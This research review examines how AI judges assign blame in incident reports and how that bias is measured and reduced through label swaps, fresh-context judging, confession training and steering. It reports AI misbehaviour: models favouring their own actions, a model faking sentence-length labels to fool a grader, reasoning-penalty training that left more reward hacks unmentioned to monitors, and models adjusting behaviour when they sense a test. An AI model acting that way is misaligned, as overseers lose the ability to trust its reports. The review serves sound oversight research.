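On average, Claude scored documents 0.10 points lower when the filename credited Claude than when it credited a rival. But it scored a sample exam answer 0.75 points higher when the filename credited Claude, and a book extract 0.56 points lower. The average was close to the result for only one of the four documents. If a company's incidents mostly resembled the exam answer, a judge could pass a test based on this average and would still be biased on most of those incidents.

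Popov ran each combination of judge, document and label 152 times. This measured the effects on the four documents very precisely, but gave little evidence about whether they would hold for others. In a follow-up, Popov used 90 texts written by models, with only 12 ratings of each version. The database test should likewise use more incidents and fewer repeats. Researchers should also report how much the shift varies between incidents, after allowing for the noise between runs.

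### Leniency and lost discrimination

A judge that gives its own model lower blame scores may have become more lenient with every operator with that label, or worse at telling guilty operators from innocent ones. The innocent twins make it possible to tell which. The judge makes a *false accusation* when it blames the operator in an innocent twin, and a *missed fault* when it fails to blame the operator in a guilty log. AUROC is the chance that a guilty log gets a higher blame score than an innocent one.

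In the invented example below, scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, and a score of 5 or more from the judge counts as blaming the operator.

| Condition (invented numbers) | Mean score, guilty | Mean score, innocent | Missed faults | False accusations | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's label | 7 | 3 | 16% | 16% | 0.92 |
| Own label: all scores fall by 1 | 6 | 2 | 31% | 7% | 0.92 |
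| Own label: only guilty scores fall, by 2 | 5 | 3 | 50% | 16% | 0.76 |

The mean shift is −1 in both own-label rows, but the problems are different. If all scores fall by 1, the judge has in effect only moved its threshold, and counting scores of 4 or more as blame would restore the original error rates. If only the guilty scores fall, no threshold can restore those rates, because the judge has become worse at recognising fault.

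A shift in the judge's threshold still makes a report unfair if the report compares parties. When both operators have the rival's label, a guilty operator gets a higher blame score than an innocent one 92% of the time. This falls to 86% when the guilty operator has the judge's own label and the innocent one has the rival's, although AUROC within each label is unchanged.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, gives each problem its own number. Let $H$ be the share of guilty operators that the judge blames, $FA$ the share of innocent ones, and $z$ the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas:

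$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(FA)\right]$$

The *sensitivity*, $d'$, measures how well the judge separates guilt from innocence, and the *criterion*, $c$, measures how reluctant it is to blame. In the invented example, $c$ rises from 0 to 0.5 in both own-label rows, so $c$ alone isn't enough to distinguish the two cases. The sensitivity differs between them, staying at 2 when all scores fall but dropping to 1 when only the guilty scores fall.

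*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models check restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's requirements. Some recommendations came with a long account of the checks the recommending model had supposedly done. When the reviews didn't say which restaurant they described, the wrongful rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 39% to 60% with the longer accounts. The models still caught 99% to 100% of the bad ones. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, even though the models' ability to tell good recommendations from bad ($d'$) rose from 2.42 to 2.66. Their threshold for rejecting a recommendation ($c$) fell from −0.94 to −1.59. The researchers conclude that the models had become more suspicious, not less able.

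The evidence that ability stayed the same is weaker than it looks. The formula gives an infinite $d'$ when a judge catches every bad recommendation, so researchers usually add half a case to the hits and one case to the total. With the roughly 285 bad recommendations in each condition, this turns 100% into 99.8%. With only 28, a perfect score would become 98.3%, and $d'$ would be about 1.9 instead of 2.66. The raw percentages clearly show the shift towards rejection, but a blame test needs harder cases to detect a change in sensitivity. AUROC avoids the correction because it uses the full range of scores. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points out that it also doesn't assume the scores follow a bell curve.

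These measurements require cases where the operator is innocent, because a test with only guilty operators would give full marks to a judge that blames everyone. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) similarly argues that scoring people who check AI-assisted work only on the errors they catch "rewards suspicion". The right level of suspicion depends on how bad a missed error is compared with a false alarm. In the restaurant experiment, the extra rejections would be justified only if a missed error were about fifteen times as bad as a false alarm.

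### Other explanations for a shift

The log records what each party could do and was supposed to do. The operator's role in the story must also stay the same, because it strongly affected blame in Carro and Lagnado's experiments. As a check, researchers can ask the judge, in a separate conversation, yes/no questions about the operator's obligations and capacity, like those Nguyen and colleagues used. If the log shows that the operator could not see customer records, but the judge answers that an AI operator could have, the label has changed how the judge reads the same facts, which counts as bias.

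Each label should appear equally often at every point in the chain of events, because position alone created the apparent loyalty to an agent's own company in the supply-chain experiments. The order in which the question lists the parties also matters. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran every comparison in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as ties. Warning the judge is not enough, since the bias remained when Brucks and Toubia told models that the order was random.

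A judge may ignore a false label because it can recognize the author from the writing. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that recent models can tell from a single text whether a person or an AI wrote it. Rewriting the log can increase self-preference. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), replacing words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but having the judge paraphrase a competitor's answer increased it. *Style, Not Self* (2026) cites earlier evidence that paraphrased text carries the paraphraser's style. Putting commands and messages into a fixed template is safer than paraphrasing them.

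An agent's choice of commands is still visible in a template, and that choice could reveal which model it is. In the story-ingredient experiment, the models only picked items from a fixed list, yet a simple classifier identified the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Researchers should therefore vary the true author as well as the label, as Chae and colleagues did, and estimate the two effects separately.

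Fixed logs are off-policy, meaning the judge didn't produce them. The self-attribution experiments found that models were much more lenient when judging what they had just done. Part of the test should therefore let the judge's model cause a failure in a sandbox, then ask it to assign blame both in the same conversation and in a fresh one.

On-policy failures are harder to interpret because a model tends to fail at things it finds difficult, and it may overlook such failures whoever is responsible. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by replacing a judge's own bad answer with an equally bad answer from another model. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers an average 39.1% probability of being the better one. Subtracting the probability it gave to other models' inferior answers left 6.8 points. Across the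 four earlier studies that the researchers reproduced, judges' uncertainty on difficult questions accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. For the database test, the control would be a similar deletion by another model in the same sandbox.

**Random inconsistency.** Some AI judges give different decisions on identical inputs. In the restaurant experiment, MiniMax M2.5 did so across three identical runs in 16.8% of conditions, compared with about 1% for two Claude Opus models. If MiniMax blamed the human operator but not the AI in one pair of runs, this would be very little evidence of bias. Running the same label twice shows how large a shift can arise by chance.

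A model that must name one culprit may give the same verdict every time even if it leans only slightly towards that answer. The test should therefore allow "nobody" and "unclear from the log" as answers. Where a forced choice is unavoidable, the probabilities the model assigns to the options are more informative than its answer. *Talent or Luck?* (Raj, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) asked models to explain people's successes and failures by effort, ability, difficulty or luck. It scored each answer as the total probability of the two internal causes, effort and ability, minus that of the two external ones. On this measure, a model that put 52% on the operator's carelessness and 48% on the vague instruction would score only 0.04, though it might name the operator every time.

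**Recognising the test.** A model that suspects a bias test may be unusually careful. To make the test less obvious, each conversation should show only one label and use realistic names and details instead of placeholders. Searching the judge's written reasoning for suspicion won't catch every case. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a post on LessWrong, researchers looking inside Anthropic's Mythos found that it recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without any sign of this in its reasoning. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes a way to find signs of test awareness inside a model and strengthen or weaken them. With models whose internals are open, researchers could use this method to run a label swap at several levels of awareness.

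How the judge receives the log can also change the result. When Popov put the exam answer and its filename into the prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored it 3.56 with no author named and 4.25 with Claude's name. When Claude opened the same text as an uploaded file, the scores were 4.77 and 4.49, so Claude's name lowered the score instead of raising it. This was a small exploratory check on one document, and the surrounding software also differed. Still, if a company's auditor opens log files with a tool, it should also do so in the test.

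### Scoring the written reports

A judge could give the human and the AI the same score and still word its reports about them differently. Human coders can record the verbs, subjects, starting point and hedges that convey blame. They also need a checklist of facts, because wording codes can't capture what a report leaves out. For the deleted database, the checklist would contain the evidence for and against each party. Coders mark which of these facts each report includes. Researchers can then test whether a label makes reports more likely to include the facts that excuse the operator. The formula for the mean paired shift works for these counts as well as for scores.

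Coders shouldn't know which label the judge saw. Before they start, someone else should replace every name with "Party 1", "Party 2" and so on, and make the pronouns neutral, because a phrase like "she overlooked" reveals that the judge saw the human version.

At least two people should code the same reports independently. Raw agreement between them can be misleading when a code is rare. Suppose two coders each mark 10% of clauses as blaming the operator. They would agree on 82% of clauses by chance, since both would leave most clauses unmarked. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

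$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If the coders agree on 90% of clauses, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.44, which is only moderate. Spiliopoulou and colleagues had the same problem. Their three human raters all agreed 81% of the time but scored only 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure. Most of the ratings were high, so much of the agreement could have been due to chance.

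Coding thousands of reports by hand is expensive, but a language model used instead may share the bias that the test is supposed to measure. If Claude writes "the agent misread the instruction" because that seems neutral to it, a Claude coder will probably call it neutral too. *Audit Without Verification* describes a simpler circularity. Its auditor also rated the quality of the evidence, but Arslan discarded those ratings, since an auditor may call the evidence absent because it failed to find a culprit. Arslan also dropped a planned analysis of what the agents' reports contained because no two independent people had checked the scoring.

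The restaurant experiment in *Beyond Accuracy* used a more workable procedure. Two models independently sorted 934 written reasons for rejecting correct recommendations into four types. Two people, who didn't know the condition or the models' answers, sorted 103 of the same reasons. Agreement (kappa) was 0.89 between the models, 0.87 between the people, and 0.71 to 0.76 between models and people. The researchers excluded a third person's answers because they matched another person's almost perfectly (0.99) and so were probably not independent.

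The two model coders agreed with each other more than with the human coders, as they would if they shared habits. Both came from one family, which included two of the five models whose reasons they were coding. It would be better to use coders from several developers and give them narrow tasks, such as listing the subject and verb of each clause, instead of asking them to decide whether a report is fair.

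Even a model coder that agrees with people on 95% of clauses could create the appearance of a bias that isn't in the reports, if most of its errors excused operators labelled as AI. The human-coded sample should therefore include enough reports with each label to compare the coder's errors across labels.

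## How can bias in blame be reduced?

Some of the biases these tests can detect are fairly easy to reduce without training a new model. The changes below alter only what the judge reads or who judges.

| Change | Bias it addresses | Evidence | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge in a fresh context | Self-attribution bias | GPT-5 separated its own working and broken patches with an AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh context, against 0.89 to 0.92 in the original conversation. | Favouritism towards a named family, and mistakes in the agents' reports |
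| Hide who acted | Favouritism based on names | Changing only an agent's name changed how readily Claude shared resources with it and, slightly, how some Claude models graded misconduct. | Recognition from writing style or choice of commands |
| Separate observations from conclusions | Copying an upstream conclusion | Deleting one clause from the supply-chain reports made auditors much more accurate when the agents were wrong. | Position effects. It also discards conclusions that were right. |
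| Use judges from several families | Leniency towards the judge's own family or its own actions | Other models mostly escape self-attribution bias when they judge the same action. | Mistakes that all families make |

The evidence is strongest for asking in a fresh context. Khullar and colleagues call the failures they found "relatively easy to avoid" this way. Developers may still prefer to ask a follow-up question in the original conversation, because it is simpler to build and the model can reuse computation it has already done. That saving matters for a monitor that checks every action, but not much for an incident report needed only once.

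Hiding who acted can remove information the judge needs. If the coding agent and the engineer in the deleted-database case become "Party 1" and "Party 2", the account no longer shows that one of them could read all the provider's documentation in seconds. A better account describes what information each party had, what it could do and what it was supposed to do, but leaves out the name of the model and its developer. These details will often reveal which party is a machine, so this method works better against a judge's favouritism towards its own model family than against a bias for or against AI in general.

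Deleting the agents' conclusions helps only when they are wrong often enough, so an auditor could instead give a verdict before reading them and another afterwards. This would keep the useful conclusions, but the auditor might just adopt the agents' conclusions in its second verdict, since models tend to overreact to advice that contradicts them. The company should therefore keep both verdicts.

A panel of judges from several families can still have a small, less obvious bias against everyone outside those families. Suppose a Claude, a GPT and a Gemini judge each take 0.6 points off the blame score of any agent from their own family. In the panel's average, an agent from any of the three families gets 0.2 points off. The human engineer and agents from other families get no reduction.

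Telling a judge to be fair seems to do much less than any of these changes. An instruction to be neutral did not change Gemini's preference for its own name in Lehr and colleagues' experiments. Khullar and colleagues saw only minor changes from phrases such as "judge this fairly", but they tested them in a fresh context, where there was little bias to remove. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* warns that an instruction to be objective typically makes an agent defend itself, but it reports no experiment on this.

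For the deleted database, a company could combine the four changes:

1. Each agent reports what it did and saw, with references to the log, and puts its opinion about the cause in a separate field.
2. A simple program replaces the names of models and developers with roles. A person adds what each party knew, could do and was supposed to do.
3. Judges from several developers read the result in fresh contexts. The question allows for the answer that nobody was at fault.
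4. After giving a verdict, each judge reads the agents' opinions. A judge who then changes the verdict has to cite a log entry that justifies the change.

Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure. The second step is probably its weakest point, because whoever writes down what each party could have done has a lot of control over who gets the blame.

### Training a model to reconcile two roles

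The procedure above also does little to correct a judge whose verdict depends on its role. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry* describes ReTAS (Reasoning via Thesis-Antithesis-Synthesis), a model trained to reach the same verdict whether it is the actor or the reviewer. The model first gives the explanation that its role suggests, then challenges it with the evidence, and then reconciles the two in a verdict.

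Suppose an agent is asked how much a company's revenue grew from 2013 to 2014, but the table it received stops at 2013. As the actor, the model first blames the incomplete table, then checks whether it overlooked the 2014 figure and confirms that it is missing. As the reviewer, the model first accuses the agent of making up a number, then checks the table, finds the gap and withdraws the accusation. Both roles should end by attributing the failure to an external cause, the incomplete table.

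The cases drew on two public datasets, one with questions about financial reports and the other with questions that require a database query. A small model, the agent, tried to answer each question from whatever evidence a search step had found. The correct verdict was an external cause if necessary evidence was missing, the agent if it had the evidence but answered wrongly, and no failure otherwise.

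GPT-5.1 then wrote two examples of the three-step reasoning for each case, one as a defensive actor and one as a critical reviewer. It was given the right verdict and instructed to act as if it had only just spotted the problem. The second step had to open with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Hold on". The training examples therefore show a discovery that never took place, and a model trained on them could learn to imitate the phrases without checking anything.

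Training took place in two stages. In the first, *supervised fine-tuning*, the model (Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion parameters) learned to reproduce GPT-5.1's examples. The second stage used a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization. The model wrote eight responses to each case, a formula scored them, and training made the responses that beat the group's average more likely. The score had three parts:

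$$R = R_{\text{format}} + 2\,R_{\text{verdict}} + 4\,R_{\text{answer}}$$

The first part rewards using the three steps, the second the correct verdict about the cause, and the third the correct answer to the original question. If each part is scored 0 or 1 before weighting, a response with the right format and answer but the wrong verdict earns 5 points out of 7, while one with the right format and verdict but the wrong answer earns 3. The formula doesn't compare the two roles directly, but they should agree because the same verdict is correct for both.

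The table shows the effect of each stage. Standard flips (excuses as the actor, blame as the reviewer) measure the role bias.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Financial: correct verdicts | Financial: standard flips | Database: correct verdicts | Database: standard flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, no roles | 51.2% | – | 33.0% | – |
| No training, prompted from two roles | 50.0% | 22.7% | 35.4% | 22.2% |
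| No training, prompted to use the three steps | 57.6% | 14.1% | 45.8% | 15.6% |
| Fine-tuning only | 67.7% | 12.4% | 61.2% | 10.6% |
| Both stages, no reward for the verdict | 65.5% | 16.8% | 56.3% | 27.2% |
| Both stages, no reward for the answer | 68.2% | 15.9% | 58.3% | 22.8% |
| ReTAS (both stages, full reward) | 71.2% | 5.4% | 61.4% | 10.2% |

On the financial task, ReTAS raised accuracy by 20 points and cut the role bias by about three quarters. Its verdict still changed with its role in 12.4% of cases, but fewer than half of those changes were standard flips. The rest went in other directions, so the remaining problem looks more like inconsistency than making excuses.

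ReTAS's result on the database task is much less impressive than its result on the financial task. According to the paper's description of its data, 672 of the 1,034 database test cases contained no failure, so an auditor that always answered "no failure" would be right 65.0% of the time. ReTAS's accuracy was 61.4%, which is worse if that figure covers the whole test set. Its verdict also changed with its role in 21.9% of the database cases. On the financial task, always giving the most common verdict would score only 42.1%, well below ReTAS's 71.2%.

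Reinforcement learning added almost nothing to fine-tuning on the database task. When it rewarded only the format and the answer, it made the model more role-biased on both tasks than fine-tuning alone did. This is worrying because developers often reward an agent only for completing its task. However, dropping the reward for the answer also increased role bias, even though the model was still rewarded for the correct verdict. That is hard to explain unless results vary a lot between training runs, and the paper doesn't report how much they vary.

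The training carried over, at least partly, to new kinds of cases. After training on the financial task alone, ReTAS made 11 standard flips in the 100 agent-to-agent records of the Ambiguous Failure Benchmark, compared with 29 for the untrained model. In the records with human users, it also blamed the agent less often than any other model tested. The researchers describe this as "distributing responsibility based on evidence", but those records have no correct verdicts to check it against. The result shows that ReTAS is more consistent on unfamiliar cases, but not that it is more accurate.

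These tasks also differ greatly from an incident report. Each training case had one agent, and any failure was known to come from either missing evidence or bad reasoning. ReTAS never had to divide blame among several parties or consider whether a person was at fault. It did beat the much larger QwQ-32B, which gave the correct verdict in 54.9% of financial cases when prompted from two roles, but QwQ-32B had no training on the task.

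The prompt-only version is more useful to a company that can't train its own auditor. On the financial task, it removed over a third of the standard flips that appeared when the researchers prompted the model from two roles. A test with simulated sales negotiations also suggests that the reconciling step matters. Sellers that reflected on each round by having an actor and a reviewer debate made a total profit of $135, compared with $157 with no reflection and $168 with the three steps. The test measured profit rather than blame, but adding a second viewpoint without a way to settle disagreements may be worse than having only one.

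### Training a model to confess

ReTAS changes how a model explains a failure, while OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train a model to disclose its own failures. After the model answers a user, a system message prompts it for a confession. The model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

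A separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the original answer. Willison (2026) quotes four OpenAI researchers who compare the method to an "anonymous tip line" where the model can turn itself in. Unlike a real informant, the model keeps the reward for the original misconduct and earns another for admitting it.

In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of its actual length, which might fool a careless grader. In its confession, the model admits that it did not meet the requirement.

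OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of answers. This is a share of all answers, including those that broke no instruction, so the share of violations that went unconfessed is higher. That share would be about 9% if half of the answers broke an instruction, and 22% if a fifth did.

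In another experiment, the model learned to fool a weak grader with its answers. Its confessions still became more accurate during training, and it eventually admitted nearly all of its violations. Apparently, admitting the trick was an easier way to earn the reward for confessions than inventing a convincing denial.

When a model confesses in the same conversation as its answer, it is in the setting where self-attribution bias appears. Khullar and colleagues mention confessions as a monitoring technique of this kind, but they did not test a model trained to confess. OpenAI reports that almost all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not realise it had made a mistake. This is only partly reassuring, because a model with self-attribution bias also sincerely fails to see its mistakes.

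A fairly simple test could show why a model leaves violations out of its confession. Researchers could show the same model its answer in a fresh context and ask for the same report. If the new report included violations missing from the confession, the original conversation would be the problem. If the new report omitted them too, the cause would be confusion or lack of ability.

Confession training probably works best when a model is concealing something it knows it did, while a fresh context helps it notice what it overlooked. The coding agent in the deleted-database case concealed nothing. It believed the records were test data, so it might have reported that it had followed its instructions. The list of uncertainties would be more useful there, because an auditor who read "I assumed this was test data" would know where to look.

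A confession also covers only the model's own compliance. An auditor that reads a full and honest confession from the agent, but nothing comparable from the engineer or the hosting provider, may blame the agent too much.

The prompt also affects whether a model confesses honestly. The blogger abhishuoza tested a confession-trained model under several kinds of pressure, and it stayed honest under most of them. But when the prompt ordered it to always claim full compliance, it confessed honestly in only about 3% of the cases where it had broken an instruction. A company that deploys an agent usually writes the system prompt, so it could use the prompt to suppress embarrassing confessions.

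*Split Personality Training* (2026) instead puts an honest reviewer into an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that developers can switch on and off. The adapter is off while the main model answers and on while the reviewer examines the answer, so developers can make the reviewer as suspicious as they like without changing how the main model works. It is unclear whether this reviewer would avoid self-attribution bias, because it shares most of its weights with the model it reviews.

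### Honest reporting can drift

Even a model that has learned to admit failure may stop doing so after later training. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) took a small model that already reported many of its failures and trained it to solve arithmetic puzzles by combining four numbers to reach a target. They rewarded only correct solutions and repeated this training 20 times.

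The 20 resulting models were similarly good at the puzzles, with success rates between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 25.7% to 90.3%. The average share changed little, from 67.7% before training to 62.8% after it. So chance determined how often a trained model admitted its failures, and the training didn't consistently teach models to hide them.

Very small differences changed the outcome. When the researchers altered only how the computer grouped its calculations, which affects tiny rounding errors, admission rates ranged from 18.6% to 84.8%. In another test, they resumed one model's training from its halfway point ten times, with different random choices each time. The final rates ranged from 11.2% to 88.0%, although this was the widest range in eight such tests.

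Feng and colleagues found the same instability in a polite phrase. When the training examples included "Thanks for the question" without any rule about when to use it, its frequency later ranged from 0 to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use it, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly at the end. Honest reporting seems unstable because nothing in the reward refers to it, not because models are especially reluctant to admit failure. This could also help explain why dropping either reward in ReTAS increased the role bias.

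The researchers reduced the variation by penalising the model for drifting from its starting behaviour, but only on answers that were wrong and properly formatted. The penalty made the smaller models somewhat worse at their tasks and the larger ones slightly better. The experiments used models far smaller than commercial agents, so the exact ranges may not apply to those agents. Even so, a developer who has measured how honestly one version of an agent reports its failures should measure it again after every round of training.

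### Steering a model's activations

Researchers can also intervene while a model is running. A *steering vector* is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's *activations*, the internal values it computes as it reads and writes. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used steering vectors to try to reduce self-preference in Llama 3.1 8B when it had to choose between its own summaries of news articles and GPT-3.5's.

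Three judges from other model families voted on which summary was better, so the researchers could tell when Llama was justified in choosing its own. They built one kind of vector by subtracting Llama's average activations for biased verdicts from its average activations for unbiased ones. They found the other by repeatedly adjusting a vector until it made Llama give the desired verdict. For comparison, they fine-tuned Llama on examples of good and bad verdicts.

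The last column of this table is an illustration based on an invented mix of 100 verdicts. The unmodified judge wrongly prefers its own summary in 20 of them, rightly prefers it in 40 and rightly prefers the rival's in 40, so it starts with 80 correct verdicts.

| Method | Unjustified self-choices corrected | Justified self-choices overturned | Correct choices of the rival overturned | Correct verdicts out of 100 (invented mix) |
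|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% | 82 |
| Averaged vector, authors named | 97% | 93% | 20% | 54 |
| Averaged vector, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% | 55 |
| Adjusted vector, authors named | 23% | 78% | 83% | 20 |
| Adjusted vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% | 61 |

Steering corrected up to 97% of the unjustified self-choices. But the averaged vectors overturned justified self-choices almost as often, so they mostly made the model vote against itself. Fine-tuning corrected only half as many biased verdicts but is the only method in the table that would improve this judge overall.

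A prompt that reminded the model of its bias corrected none of the unjustified choices. The paper also reports that the prompt overturned all of the justified ones, which would be strange, since the model could hardly have known which choices were justified. The figure for justified choices may instead be the share that stayed the same, in which case the reminder had almost no effect.

There are no results yet on whether steering reduces bias in blame. Steering also requires access to a model's activations, which a company using Claude or GPT through an API doesn't have. A model's developer could still use it in research, for example to check whether the model's leniency towards its own patches has the same internal source as its leniency towards other models in its family.

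### Groundless self-blame

If a steered auditor behaved like the steered Llama, it would blame its own model more often, whether or not that model was at fault. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry* warns of a similar result from prompts that force an agent to take the opposing view, though again without measuring it. There is some reason to take the risk seriously, since most of the models the paper tested already blamed the agent heavily in disputes with a human user, and Replit's agent exaggerated its own failure after its user accused it.

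A report in which an agent takes too much blame is no more useful than one full of excuses, even though it may make the agent look admirably honest. In the database case, the company might replace the coding agent and leave the engineer's overly broad credentials in place. Groundless self-blame is also convenient for everyone else involved, including the companies that built and deployed the agent, so they have less reason to look for it than for excuses.

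Adding matching test cases in which the accused model did nothing wrong would expose models that assign blame indiscriminately. OpenAI's 4.4% figure counts only missed confessions, so a model that confessed to everything would score a perfect 0%. OpenAI counts false confessions separately, and its grader scores confessions for accuracy, so indiscriminate confessing should not be rewarded. Similarly, in 3,299 of ReTAS's 6,251 financial training cases, evidence was missing or there was no failure, and the model lost the reward for the verdict if it blamed the agent.

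### Teaching a model to hide its faults

Google avoids penalising a model for writing about committing a fault, even when the aim is to reduce faults. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives an example of why. In one training run, a penalty for *reward hacks*, which are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too.

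*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of its hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. Hacks that went unmentioned in the model's reasoning would have risen from about 11 to 46, and those that were mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. Most hacks still appeared in the reasoning, but a monitor reading it would have seen a slight drop in hacking when the total had risen.

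This run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so it doesn't show that Gemini 4 Argon hides its hacks. The penalty on the reasoning probably caused the change, because in a similar run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning.

Incident narratives could go wrong in the same way. If a developer penalises phrases such as "the agent ignored the warning" to make reports more neutral, the model might learn either to describe the evidence fairly or to leave the warning out. Training on customer ratings could create similar pressure if customers give lower ratings to agents that admit mistakes. Confession training avoids this by never penalising an admission. A developer who wants to train on incident reports could score them against a log that the agent can't edit, so that leaving out the warning lowers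 the score more than mentioning it.
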